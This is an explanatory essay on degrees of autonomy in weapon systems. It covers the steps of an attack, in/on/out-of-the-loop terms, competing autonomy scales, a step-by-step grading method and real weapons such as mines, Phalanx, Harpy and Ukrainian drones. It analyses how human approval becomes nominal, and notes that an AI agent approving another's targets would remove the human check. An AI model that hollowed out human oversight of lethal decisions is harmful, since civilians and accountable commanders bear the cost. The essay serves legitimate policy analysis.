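# Degrees of autonomy in weapon systems and the gradual erosion of human judgement

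## Who decides when a weapon attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select (pick out) and engage (use force against) particular targets without further human intervention. Such weapons need not be new or sophisticated. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts mines among them in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and in 1907 states agreed their first limits on sea mines that explode on contact. Later examples include close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, active protection systems that do the same for a tank, and certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area and are destroyed when they attack. Only some of these contain artificial intelligence.

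Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching who could intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as developers expand the types of targets and where the weapons are used, and bring artificial intelligence into targeting. States have debated new rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to continue talks until 2028 but did not commit to a binding treaty, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

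An attack involves many decisions, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest to people. Partly for this reason, it is often hard to say who decided without going through the attack step by step.

### The steps of an attack

The US Department of Defense's doctrine for joint targeting (2018) divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" includes identifying the target, while "target" covers both choosing what to attack and approving the attack. Counting those two separately gives seven steps. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles.

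The first step is to find the radar. An analyst may notice an odd shape in drone footage, or a receiver on an aircraft may pick up the radar's signal and mark its position. Often the receiver raises the alert and the analyst decides whether it deserves a closer look.

The crew then identifies the object, using sensors to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. A person compares the sensor picture with what she knows about radars, decoys and the area. Software compares sensor data with a stored pattern, which is called a target profile when a weapon uses it to trigger an attack. The two methods fail in different ways. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an experiment in which a vision program labelled a picture of a lion as a library after researchers made changes too small for the human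 eye to notice.

The radar now drives off. A camera operator can track it by hand, or software can keep the camera on it while the operator watches. If they lose it, they have to identify it again, and perhaps find it again.

Selecting a target means choosing which of the objects in view to attack, such as a particular radar. A commander may choose the radar from a list. A decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions but does not fire, may put the radar at the top of that list. A loitering munition may dive at the first object that matches its target profile.

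Under US Department of Defense doctrine, a strike needs approval from someone with the authority to give it. Staff first check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected sites. They also estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Software can run many of these checks, but where a strike might hurt civilians, the doctrine forbids staff to decide "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

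When commanders activate an autonomous weapon, they approve its possible strikes in advance, and nobody approves each strike individually. The ICRC holds that before activating the weapon, the commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is much harder to judge than whether a single strike on one radar would be lawful.

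Either a human or a machine can also control the engagement. A pilot may guide a missile by hand all the way to its target, or fire it and leave the last seconds to terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon onto its target. The weapon may also fire without anyone operating it. Afterwards, an analyst using photographs, software comparing images from before and after the attack, or both together assess the damage and decide whether to attack again.

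These steps can overlap. The doctrine allows staff to work on several in parallel, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the whole sequence with much less coordination and approval. There is no natural point at which the machine's share ends. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, identify and track targets and time the shot, provided that an operator has selected the target. At the other extreme, a landmine covers every step from finding to engaging with what SIPRI describes as a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms. The soldier who laid it may be far away or dead by then.

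### Automated and autonomous

People who work on these weapons disagree about whether a landmine is autonomous or only automatic. Disagreement over the distinction between the two terms is older than the debate about weapons.

SIPRI starts by defining autonomy broadly, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, through the interaction of its program with its surroundings. A mine is autonomous in this sense. A narrower usage separates automated machines from autonomous ones. An automated system follows rules its makers fixed in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system, in the version SIPRI quotes from the defence analyst Andrew Williams, understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among several courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

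Autonomous weapons have proved hard to distinguish from automated ones. Some engineers think that an autonomous system is just a more complex automated one, which would make any boundary arbitrary. Others see a difference in kind but have no agreed way to measure it. The classification matters because a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a weapon classed as automated.

The Phalanx is an American gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) argues that such defences are better described as "automatic" than "autonomous", because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. Human Rights Watch therefore left them out of the ban it wanted. The ICRC counts close-in guns as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode, because no person chooses the individual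 target after activation. The two organisations agree on how the gun works, but Human Rights Watch classifies it by how freely the machine operates and the ICRC by what the person no longer does.

A very demanding definition can miss the weapons that states are developing. Wyatt makes this objection in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* to the "higher-level intent" wording that the British Ministry of Defence adopted. He thinks no government is likely to want a weapon whose behaviour it cannot predict. If he is right, a rule built on that definition would restrict almost nothing.

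Who decides when a weapon attacks depends less on how sophisticated its software is than on which steps the software performs. SIPRI reached much the same view and studied autonomy function by function, since a weapon that navigates by itself raises fewer concerns than one that selects its own targets. Sophistication still affects whether a user can predict what the weapon will do, especially if its software keeps learning after activation. But even a crude weapon, such as a landmine, can leave people with no part in choosing the target.

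Even the phrase "select and engage" is open to interpretation. In a paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2016) uses "select" to cover searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target. American policy uses the word only for the last of these, so an operator can "select" a target that a machine has already found, identified and tracked.

### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known vocabulary avoids the question of sophistication and sorts weapons by what they leave for a person to do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, spread it in this debate. The organisation did not coin the terms, and presented them as a division already in common use:

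- Human in the loop: the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can do both by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

The armed drones of 2012 belonged in the first group. A close-in gun supervised by an operator who can override it belongs in the second, and a landmine belongs in the third.

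The scheme is easy to remember, but its categories can be stretched. Human Rights Watch recognised this from the start and used "fully autonomous weapon" both for out-of-the-loop weapons and for those with a nominal supervisor who can supervise very little. It quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and a supporter of such weapons, who accepted that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Five months later, Human Rights Watch asked whether one person managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would still be exercising an appropriate level of judgement. An operator also cannot override an engagement that is over before she has understood it. Some weapons move between categories during a mission, which engineers call sliding autonomy. A loop label therefore describes a weapon in a particular mode, and it is accurate only while the person has the time and information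 to exercise the control it implies.

### Three legal rules that call for judgement

The person's role matters in law as well as in ethics. International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, contains three rules on attacks, and how they apply depends on the circumstances at the time. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise one to fire.

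Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a radar beside an occupied block of flats might pass that test on the night of a major air operation and fail it a week later, after the front has moved.

Precautions are the steps attackers must take, as far as feasible, to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a crew must call off a strike if it sees that the lorry it took for a military vehicle is carrying refugees.

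The ICRC argues that all three rules depend on human judgement about a specific context, which a generalised target profile cannot provide. Its best example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only during that use, but a profile that matches it will also match the same model full of fleeing civilians. A warship is an easier case because its status seldom changes between the weapon's activation and the strike. The ICRC would therefore limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

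Some lawyers argue that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it, so a machine that did it as well as a person would satisfy them. Lawyers disagree partly over how to read the text and partly over whether any machine could weigh military advantage against civilian lives. Under either reading, a force would not comply if neither the software nor the operator did the weighing.

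### What the machine may do and what the person still does

That last possibility is easy to miss because people tend to treat two questions about a weapon as one. The first is what the machine is able and permitted to do, and engineers and lawyers can settle much of that from the design, the software settings and the rules of engagement. The second is what the person still does in practice, which requires finding out how operators spend their time, what they can see, and what happens when the machine is wrong.

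A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. A brigade flies armed drones whose software marks suspected military vehicles on a screen. No drone can fire until an operator approves the target. In March, an operator receives about five proposed targets per shift. She watches the full video, checks the map for hospitals and schools, and radios the nearest observation post if the picture is unclear. She rejects roughly one in five.

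By September the front is busier and she receives eighty proposals. After months of mostly sound proposals, she has come to expect the software to be right. She glances at the marked box for a few seconds and presses "approve" almost every time. Nobody has updated the software, widened its permissions or rewritten the procedure, and the log still records a human approval before every strike, as it did in March.

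An inspector with the technical file and the written procedure would correctly classify the drone in September as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, just as before. But the operator no longer uses the video, the map or the radio call before an attack, so she has lost most of her chances to notice that the software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier. She may have slid into automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. She may also just have no time to check. Her falling refusal rate doesn't show whether she has stopped judging, because the proposals she now gets might be easier. To find out, the inspector would have to see how she responds to a bad proposal.

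## Choosing a scale of autonomy

An inspector can choose from several published scales to record more about a drone's autonomy than whether a human is in the loop. Some scales measure how much of a decision the machine takes over, while others measure its complexity or how many tasks it can do. A landmine rates very high on a scale of how little people can intervene, but very low on a scale of complexity.

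### Ten levels from undersea robotics

The best-known scale was designed for undersea robots rather than weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how a person and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. The robots of the time did simple jobs. For example, one arm in Sheridan's laboratory could take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The scale gives ten ways to divide such a job between the person and the computer.

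| Level | Division of the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over for the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and takes it if the person approves |
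| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | The computer's program settles whether to do the job at all and whether to report it |

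The scale is appealing largely because an outsider can check most of its levels. For example, an inspector can find out whether a person chose from a list or approved a single proposal.

For weapons, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 nothing happens until the operator approves, while at level 6 the action goes ahead unless she stops it. In the 1978 version of the scale, she had plenty of time to stop it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated level 6 so that she had only a "restricted time to veto". Inspectors could therefore rate a weapon as level 6 whether it gives the operator ten minutes or two seconds.

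Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports after it acts. This difference matters to someone supervising a robot arm, who can put back a nut that the arm removed by mistake. A report after a strike on a vehicle comes too late to help the people inside, though it may prevent the next mistake.

The scale also gives one number to a machine that may do several jobs. A drone can fly its route at level 7 but fire its weapons at level 5, so neither number describes the whole drone.

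### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this problem by splitting automation into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. In an attack on a mobile radar, a receiver that sweeps the area for signals acquires information, and software that matches a signal to a known type of radar analyses that information. Choosing which radar to strike is the decision, and flying the missile into it carries the decision out. Four separate levels could describe a weapon that automates the first two functions almost completely but leaves the decision to a person.

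The model was meant for engineers deciding what to automate, so its primary criteria are the effects on the operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (monitoring a machine less because it has usually worked) and loss of skills. The secondary criteria are the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

Experiments suggest that it matters which function the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people gained most from having it carry out their decisions. When it failed, those who had left that step to the machine recovered less well.

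One of the four functions, "deciding", is too broad for weapons because it covers both choosing a target and approving the strike. A force may let software choose the target but require a person to approve the strike. It is hard to judge whether that person is really deciding even when the scale gives each step its own level, and harder when the two steps share one.

### Five levels of control over an attack

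Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired the campaigning group International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this research to weapons. Sharkey (2018) set out five levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* and gave his verdict on each.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack | Ideal |
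| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

The step from approval to a timed veto reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If she is distracted, has lost her video link or can't tell whether the people on her screen are armed, a weapon that needs her approval holds its fire, but one she can only veto attacks. International humanitarian law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Sharkey objects that a timed veto undermines presumptions of this kind. The time limit also makes doubt less likely to arise, because people under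 pressure tend to accept the first plausible explanation. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone glances around and sees that a wolf is after his goats.

Sharkey nonetheless rejects mandatory approval too, because of automation bias. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who approved or rejected the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. This is good evidence that approval can fail, but weaker evidence that it must. Sharkey admits that people may also take the top target on a ranked list, yet he accepts lists if the operator has enough time and attention. He doesn't explain why the same conditions could not make approval acceptable.

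His scale also mixes the division of labour between person and machine with whether the person deliberates. An earlier version, in ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity*, defined the top level of control as a person selecting the target and starting the attack. By 2018 the person also had to deliberate. An inspector can read the division of labour from a manual, but not whether anyone deliberated. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control raise the same difficulty. No level of the scale guarantees all of these conditions, which include full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack, enough time for that thought, and a quick way to call off the attack.

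### Three meanings of autonomy

People also disagree about how autonomous a weapon is because they mean different things by the word. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separate three dimensions:

- The human's relation to the machine: whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.
- The machine's complexity: from a tripwire, through rule-based software, to a robot that teaches itself to walk.
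- The kind of decision the machine takes over.

The paper's example is a toaster and a mine. They match on the first two dimensions, human control and machine complexity, because both run without a human once set and both are simple switches. Only the third dimension, the type of decision being automated, explains why the mine is dangerous and the toaster is not. The dimensions are independent, so a more complex machine does not necessarily take over more decisions. In the dispute over whether the Phalanx gun is automatic or autonomous, the side calling it automatic was judging by its complexity, while the other side was judging by the degree of human control.

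The scheme is better for drawing distinctions than for grading autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz say there are no clear boundaries between automatic, automated and autonomous machines. They list many tasks within an attack, from tracking to detonation, and note that some matter more than others for human control, but do not rank them.

The researcher Heather Roff broke down 284 weapons from five leading exporting countries by capability, in a database described in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016). She recorded which of about twenty capabilities, such as homing or target identification, each weapon had, and grouped these capabilities into three indices. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and on identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or plan. Her coding makes it easy to compare hundreds of weapons, but it does not show whether a person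 checks the targets a weapon identifies.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The board is a committee of independent advisers to the defense secretary. The armed services had spent a lot of time and money on competing definitions, and many of their schemes relied on a misreading of Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing what a person and a computer were doing at a given moment, but developers had treated each level as a step toward a better machine.

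The Board thought that a system could be at several levels at once during a real mission, because several functions run at the same time and people and computers pass them back and forth as circumstances change. Using levels also led designers to concentrate on the computer and neglect how well it worked with its operator, which the Board blamed for brittle designs that needed extra people to fill the gaps. It reported that a single patrol by "unmanned" aircraft could need 170 people to support it.

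The Board wanted designers to set levels aside and examine whom in the chain of command the automation helps, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what is lost in one area by a gain in another. For instance, software tuned to expected situations may handle unexpected ones badly. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing, repeated the idea three years later.

The Board was advising people who design and buy equipment, and it wanted them to use more autonomy. Its framework has no threshold at which a duty begins, which someone applying a restriction needs. The Board's best objection to levels of autonomy is that a system can be at several levels at once. This objection applies to giving a whole weapon one level, but not to giving each function a level and noting when that level changes. The Board also held that humans supervise every autonomous system to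 some degree, which is hard to reconcile with a landmine whose owner left years ago.

Defenders of autonomy levels often cite the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering body, drew up and American regulators adopted. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, treats them as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for rules in a field where safety matters. But some researchers see fatal crashes of automated cars as symptoms of problems with these levels.

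A better defence is that levels can be used to state what the law requires of people, which implies nothing about how intelligent the machine is. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) put a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels into "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks, and the "then" part gives the kind of shared control the law would require. Under such rules, a human veto might be enough for a gun shooting at missiles over open sea, but a person might have to choose each target in a town.

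It is much less clear whether levels also predict how well people perform. Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed the "lumberjack effect", in which greater automation improves performance while the machine works but makes it worse when the machine fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move from artificial tasks to realistic ones. David Kaber accepts much of this criticism but still sees a use for levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) proposes repairing them by adding descriptions of how people respond at each one. For now, levels are safer for describing who does what than for predicting how well the person will do it.

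### Newer scales for AI agents

Many newer scales concern AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks such as searching the web or running code. A military headquarters could use an agent to draw up a target list, but these general scales do not account for what distinguishes an attack from other tasks.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. From the lowest autonomy to the highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and from the range of actions open to it. Even a powerful agent can be designed to consult its user before every step. A gun that can only shoot at incoming missiles may fire without human involvement. Like Sharkey, they worry that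 a user who only approves may end up giving meaningless approvals.

Using this scale unchanged for weapons would be risky, because the "user" can be another AI agent. If one program proposed targets and a second approved them, the weapon would have an approver but no human in the loop.

Other scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one that runs from systems able to do "a single automated task" to systems that do every task without oversight. A landmine would rank lowest because it does a single task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) rates agents by inspecting their code. For a weapon, that could help establish what the software permits, but not what its operators do.

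The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person decides whether to act on the computer's choice. At level 4 on Sharkey's scale, the person can only veto that choice, and at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the person approves it. A contract that requires "level 4" without naming the scale could mean any of these.

There is still no accepted test of full autonomy for weapons, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that one definition could serve every purpose, just as a geneticist and a hunter need different definitions of a yellow Labrador. They propose a broad base definition to which users add terms for their weapon and purpose. The base definition should not assume a particular kind of target or require the machine to learn while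 in use. A weapon that learned in use could hardly pass the tests it needs before deployment, so a definition that required learning would settle much of the argument in advance.

### A procedure for classifying a weapon

A short record can combine the useful parts of these schemes. It lists the steps of an attack (find, identify, track, select, approve, engage and assess), with one of five grades for each. The grades condense Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and keep Sharkey's distinction between approval and veto.

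| Grade | Meaning | Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A person does the step without advice from the machine | 1 |
| Advice | The machine offers options or recommends one, and a person chooses | 2–4 |
| Consent | The machine proceeds only if a person agrees | 5 |
| Veto | The machine proceeds unless a person stops it | 6 |
| Machine | The machine proceeds and nobody can stop it in time | 7–10 |

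The "approve" grade applies to a single strike. If a commander approved a series of strikes in advance, the classifier should note that separately.

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars. It searches for radar signals, matches them to a target profile and tracks their source without human help, so "find", "identify" and "track" are graded "machine". It then selects a radar, alerts an operator and dives at it unless the operator aborts, so "select", "approve" and "engage" are graded "veto". Afterwards, an analyst studies photographs of the site without software, so "assess" is graded "person".

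Next, the classifier records four facts about how the army will use the munition:

1. Target type. Here it is air-defence radars, which are military by nature. A profile that matched lorries would pose a much harder problem.
2. Area. The munition may attack anywhere within 20 kilometres of a set point, and the record should state whether there are towns inside that circle.
3. Duration. It can search for six hours, during which civilians may move into the area.
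4. Chance to intervene. The operator gets an alert 15 seconds before impact and can abort until 3 seconds before. Delays on the link use up another 2 seconds, which leaves her 10. If she is supervising four munitions and they all send alerts at once, she has 2.5 seconds for each.

The last calculation can change a grade. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can stop the munition but does not have time to find out whether she should. The record should then state that the veto is only nominal. If the munition still attacks when jamming cuts the link, the three "veto" grades become "machine", so each mode of operation needs its own record.

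These grades come from the system's design and written procedure, so every strike would still be graded "consent" for the drone operator who approves eighty proposals a shift at a glance. Anyone classifying a system should also record how long operators take to decide, what they look at and how many weapons they handle.

If the grades are numbered from 1 to 5 and added up, the total can hide the most important difference between two weapons. Consider a hypothetical drone whose software finds, identifies and tracks vehicles, guides the missile and assesses the damage on its own, while a person chooses and approves every target without advice. Five steps at 5 and two at 1 make 27. A sentry gun could get the same total if a guard switches it on when he sees movement and checks the result, but the gun identifies, tracks and selects its target and fires without asking anyone. The scores are equal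 even though a person chooses only the drone's targets.

The sum also treats all steps between grades as equal. Moving from "person" to "advice" in damage assessment adds one point, and so does moving from "consent" to "veto" in approving a strike, although only the second change lets the weapon kill someone if the operator does not respond. Weights would not solve this, because a large enough gain in human control over minor tasks could still offset a loss of control over the choice of target.

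A total would also leave out the conditions of use. If the army limited the munition to a radius of 2 kilometres and ten minutes of searching, the munition would search a hundredth of the area for a thirty-sixth of the time. Area multiplied by time, for which the commander must answer, would fall by a factor of 3,600, but all seven grades would stay the same, so the total would too. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer from the record can set conditions on particular entries. For example, a rule could forbid "veto" or "machine" under "select" for any weapon whose target profile could match a civilian vehicle.

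## Classifying real weapons, function by function

A naval mine is a good first test of the seven-step record because its mechanism is simple. The oldest type explodes when a hull touches it. A modern influence mine lies on the seabed, where its sensors measure a passing ship's magnetic field, noise and effect on water pressure. It detonates when the readings match a stored pattern.

The crew that lays a naval mine makes every choice beforehand. They pick the spot and the strength of signal that will set the mine off. On many models they can also set a delay before it arms, the number of ships that must pass before it can detonate, and a date on which it deactivates. After that, most mines cannot receive commands, and a large merchant ship can set off a mine meant for a warship. The 1907 limits required a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour of its crew losing control of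 it.

The Phalanx gun searches the sky around a ship with one radar and tracks what it finds with another. Its computer classifies an object as a threat if it is moving fast enough and on a course close enough to the ship. The gun then fires at the object, follows its own shells on radar and corrects its aim. The target profile is a pattern of movement that a friendly aircraft can match. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target.

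The ship's crew chooses the gun's mode and decides when to switch it on. In automatic mode, an operator can still order it to hold fire but can't recall shells already fired. The land version, C-RAM ("counter-rocket, artillery and mortar"), protects bases. Firing there is harder than on the open sea because friendly helicopters fly overhead and there is often a town nearby, so C-RAM uses shells that self-destruct in the air if they miss.

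The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that finds and attacks radars. Before launch, its crew loads a list of radar types and sets the area to search. The Harpy then compares the signals its receiver picks up with that list and dives at the source of a match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* dates this ability to the early 1990s and describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition. In the original version, the operator can't call off the dive. Its receiver also can't detect a block of flats beside the radar, so the commander has to weigh the danger to people nearby before launch.

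The last of the four is the Molniya, a Russian attack drone built from foam and plywood. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains its terminal guidance. An operator watches the drone's video and locks onto a target. Software then follows that object by its contrast and movement and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software does not classify the object, so this version of the Molniya has no target profile and steers into whatever the operator has locked onto.

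The table grades each weapon in one common mode. The Molniya's grading is based on the assumption that the operator can cancel the lock while the link lasts.

| | Influence mine, armed | Phalanx or C-RAM, automatic, operator watching | Harpy, launched | Molniya, operator on the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Identify | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
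| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine after the lock |
| Select | Machine | Veto | Machine | Person |
| Approve | Machine | Veto | Machine | Person |
| Engage | Machine | Veto | Machine | Veto; machine if the link fails |
| Assess | Person, if anyone checks | Machine | Person | Person |
| Target profile | A ship's magnetic, sound and pressure signals | Speed and course of an incoming object | Radar signals on a stored list | None |
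| Area | Around one fixed spot | A few kilometres around the gun | The search area set before launch | The path to the locked object |
| Time left alone | Months or years | Seconds per target | Hours | Seconds to minutes |
| What people can stop | Usually nothing | Further firing | Nothing | The dive, until the link fails |

The mine and the Harpy get the same seven grades and differ only in the rows below them. The Harpy searches for objects that are nearly always military, and its search ends within hours, while the mine may still be armed after the war ends. The Molniya is the only one of the four weapons that uses machine vision, and it leaves the most decisions to people.

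### The same machine at different points on the scale

Each column describes a weapon in one mode, and the crew can change the mode with a switch. Brian Cox, a retired US Army judge advocate, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that C-RAM can count as semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous depending on how a unit uses it. If the computer proposes a target and waits for the operator to press a button, the entries for "select", "approve" and "engage" are all "consent". In automatic mode they become "veto", and if the operator leaves the console they become "machine".

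Cox concludes that categories based on human involvement are too imprecise to use. This is a fair criticism of giving C-RAM a single label, but recording each mode in a separate column avoids the problem. He also argues that people make C-RAM's targeting decisions in every mode, because engineers wrote the rules it applies. By that reasoning, a landmine's manufacturer selects everyone who steps on it. C-RAM's engineers only chose a rule for a class of objects, years earlier, without knowing what would be in the air on a given night.

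Even when the switch stays in one position, the operator's power to intervene varies with the target. Suppose a gun's radar detects a missile five kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 17 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in less than six. An operator who has time to check whether the slower target is a friendly aircraft may only have time to watch the faster one, which leaves her with a veto she cannot use in practice.

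The crew also chooses the Harpy's target list, which can hold the signal of a single type of air-defence radar or the signals of every military radar the enemy is known to own. A longer list leaves more of the choice of target to the munition and makes it more likely that one entry resembles a signal from someone else's equipment.

Whether a person or the munition selects the target depends on the search area and flight time as well as the target list. Suppose a commander knows of one enemy radar and launches a Harpy into a circle five kilometres across, where she has good reason to think no other radar could match the list. The munition still does the searching, but she has in effect picked the target, and a classifier could defend grading "select" as "person". If she widens the circle to 50 kilometres, the area grows a hundredfold and may hold radars she doesn't know about, so the munition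 selects the target. Leaving it in the air for longer has a similar effect, because other radars can move into the small circle after she last checked it.

Terminal guidance operates over a much shorter distance, but that distance can also grow. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If better software let the operator lock on from ten kilometres away, the drone would fly alone for six minutes, long enough for a lorry to pull in beside a queue of civilian cars. The grade would not change, because a person would still have selected the target, but her choice would rest on much older information by the time the drone struck.

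### Software updates and lost links

A software update can increase a weapon's autonomy more than any of these settings can. The Molniya already carries a camera and a processor. If engineers replaced the program that follows a locked object with one that searches for anything resembling a lorry, and the processor were fast enough, "find", "identify", "select" and "approve" would pass from the person to the machine. The airframe, the warhead and the weapon's entry in the army's inventory would stay the same.

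Gerald Mako argues in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that military institutions are badly prepared for weapons whose abilities change, because their procedures for regulating, buying and maintaining a piece of equipment do not allow for it to gain new abilities a week later. A classification should therefore name the software version it applies to and expire when that version changes.

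When its radio link fails, a weapon switches to a fallback mode that its designers programmed. The Molniya goes on to hit an object that a person chose, so only the classification of "engage" changes. Another drone might fly home. A munition that keeps hunting for targets on its own then works like a Harpy, even if its operator could veto attacks before. Because jamming is so common in Ukraine, drones there may make most of their attacks in fallback mode, and an inspector should ask about that mode first.

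### Drones that choose their own targets in combat

In Ukraine, it still usually takes three to six people for one small drone to hit a target, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Terminal guidance makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) cites Bondar's finding that drones with AI guidance often need one or two attempts per target, while others need eight or nine. Low cost helps the technology spread. CSIS's study of Russian drones cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs ten times as much as even a well-equipped Molniya.

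In March 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine. Her CSIS report that month, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, described human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage. Some operations were already close to removing humans from those decisions. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators picked groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could then rank targets by computer vision and continue without a signal.

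Reports of drones that go further come from tests, manufacturers and the battlefield, and the evidence is uneven. The most dramatic claim is about a one-off Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, described publicly in June 2026. By his account, ten quadcopters flew to the front, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets they found in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

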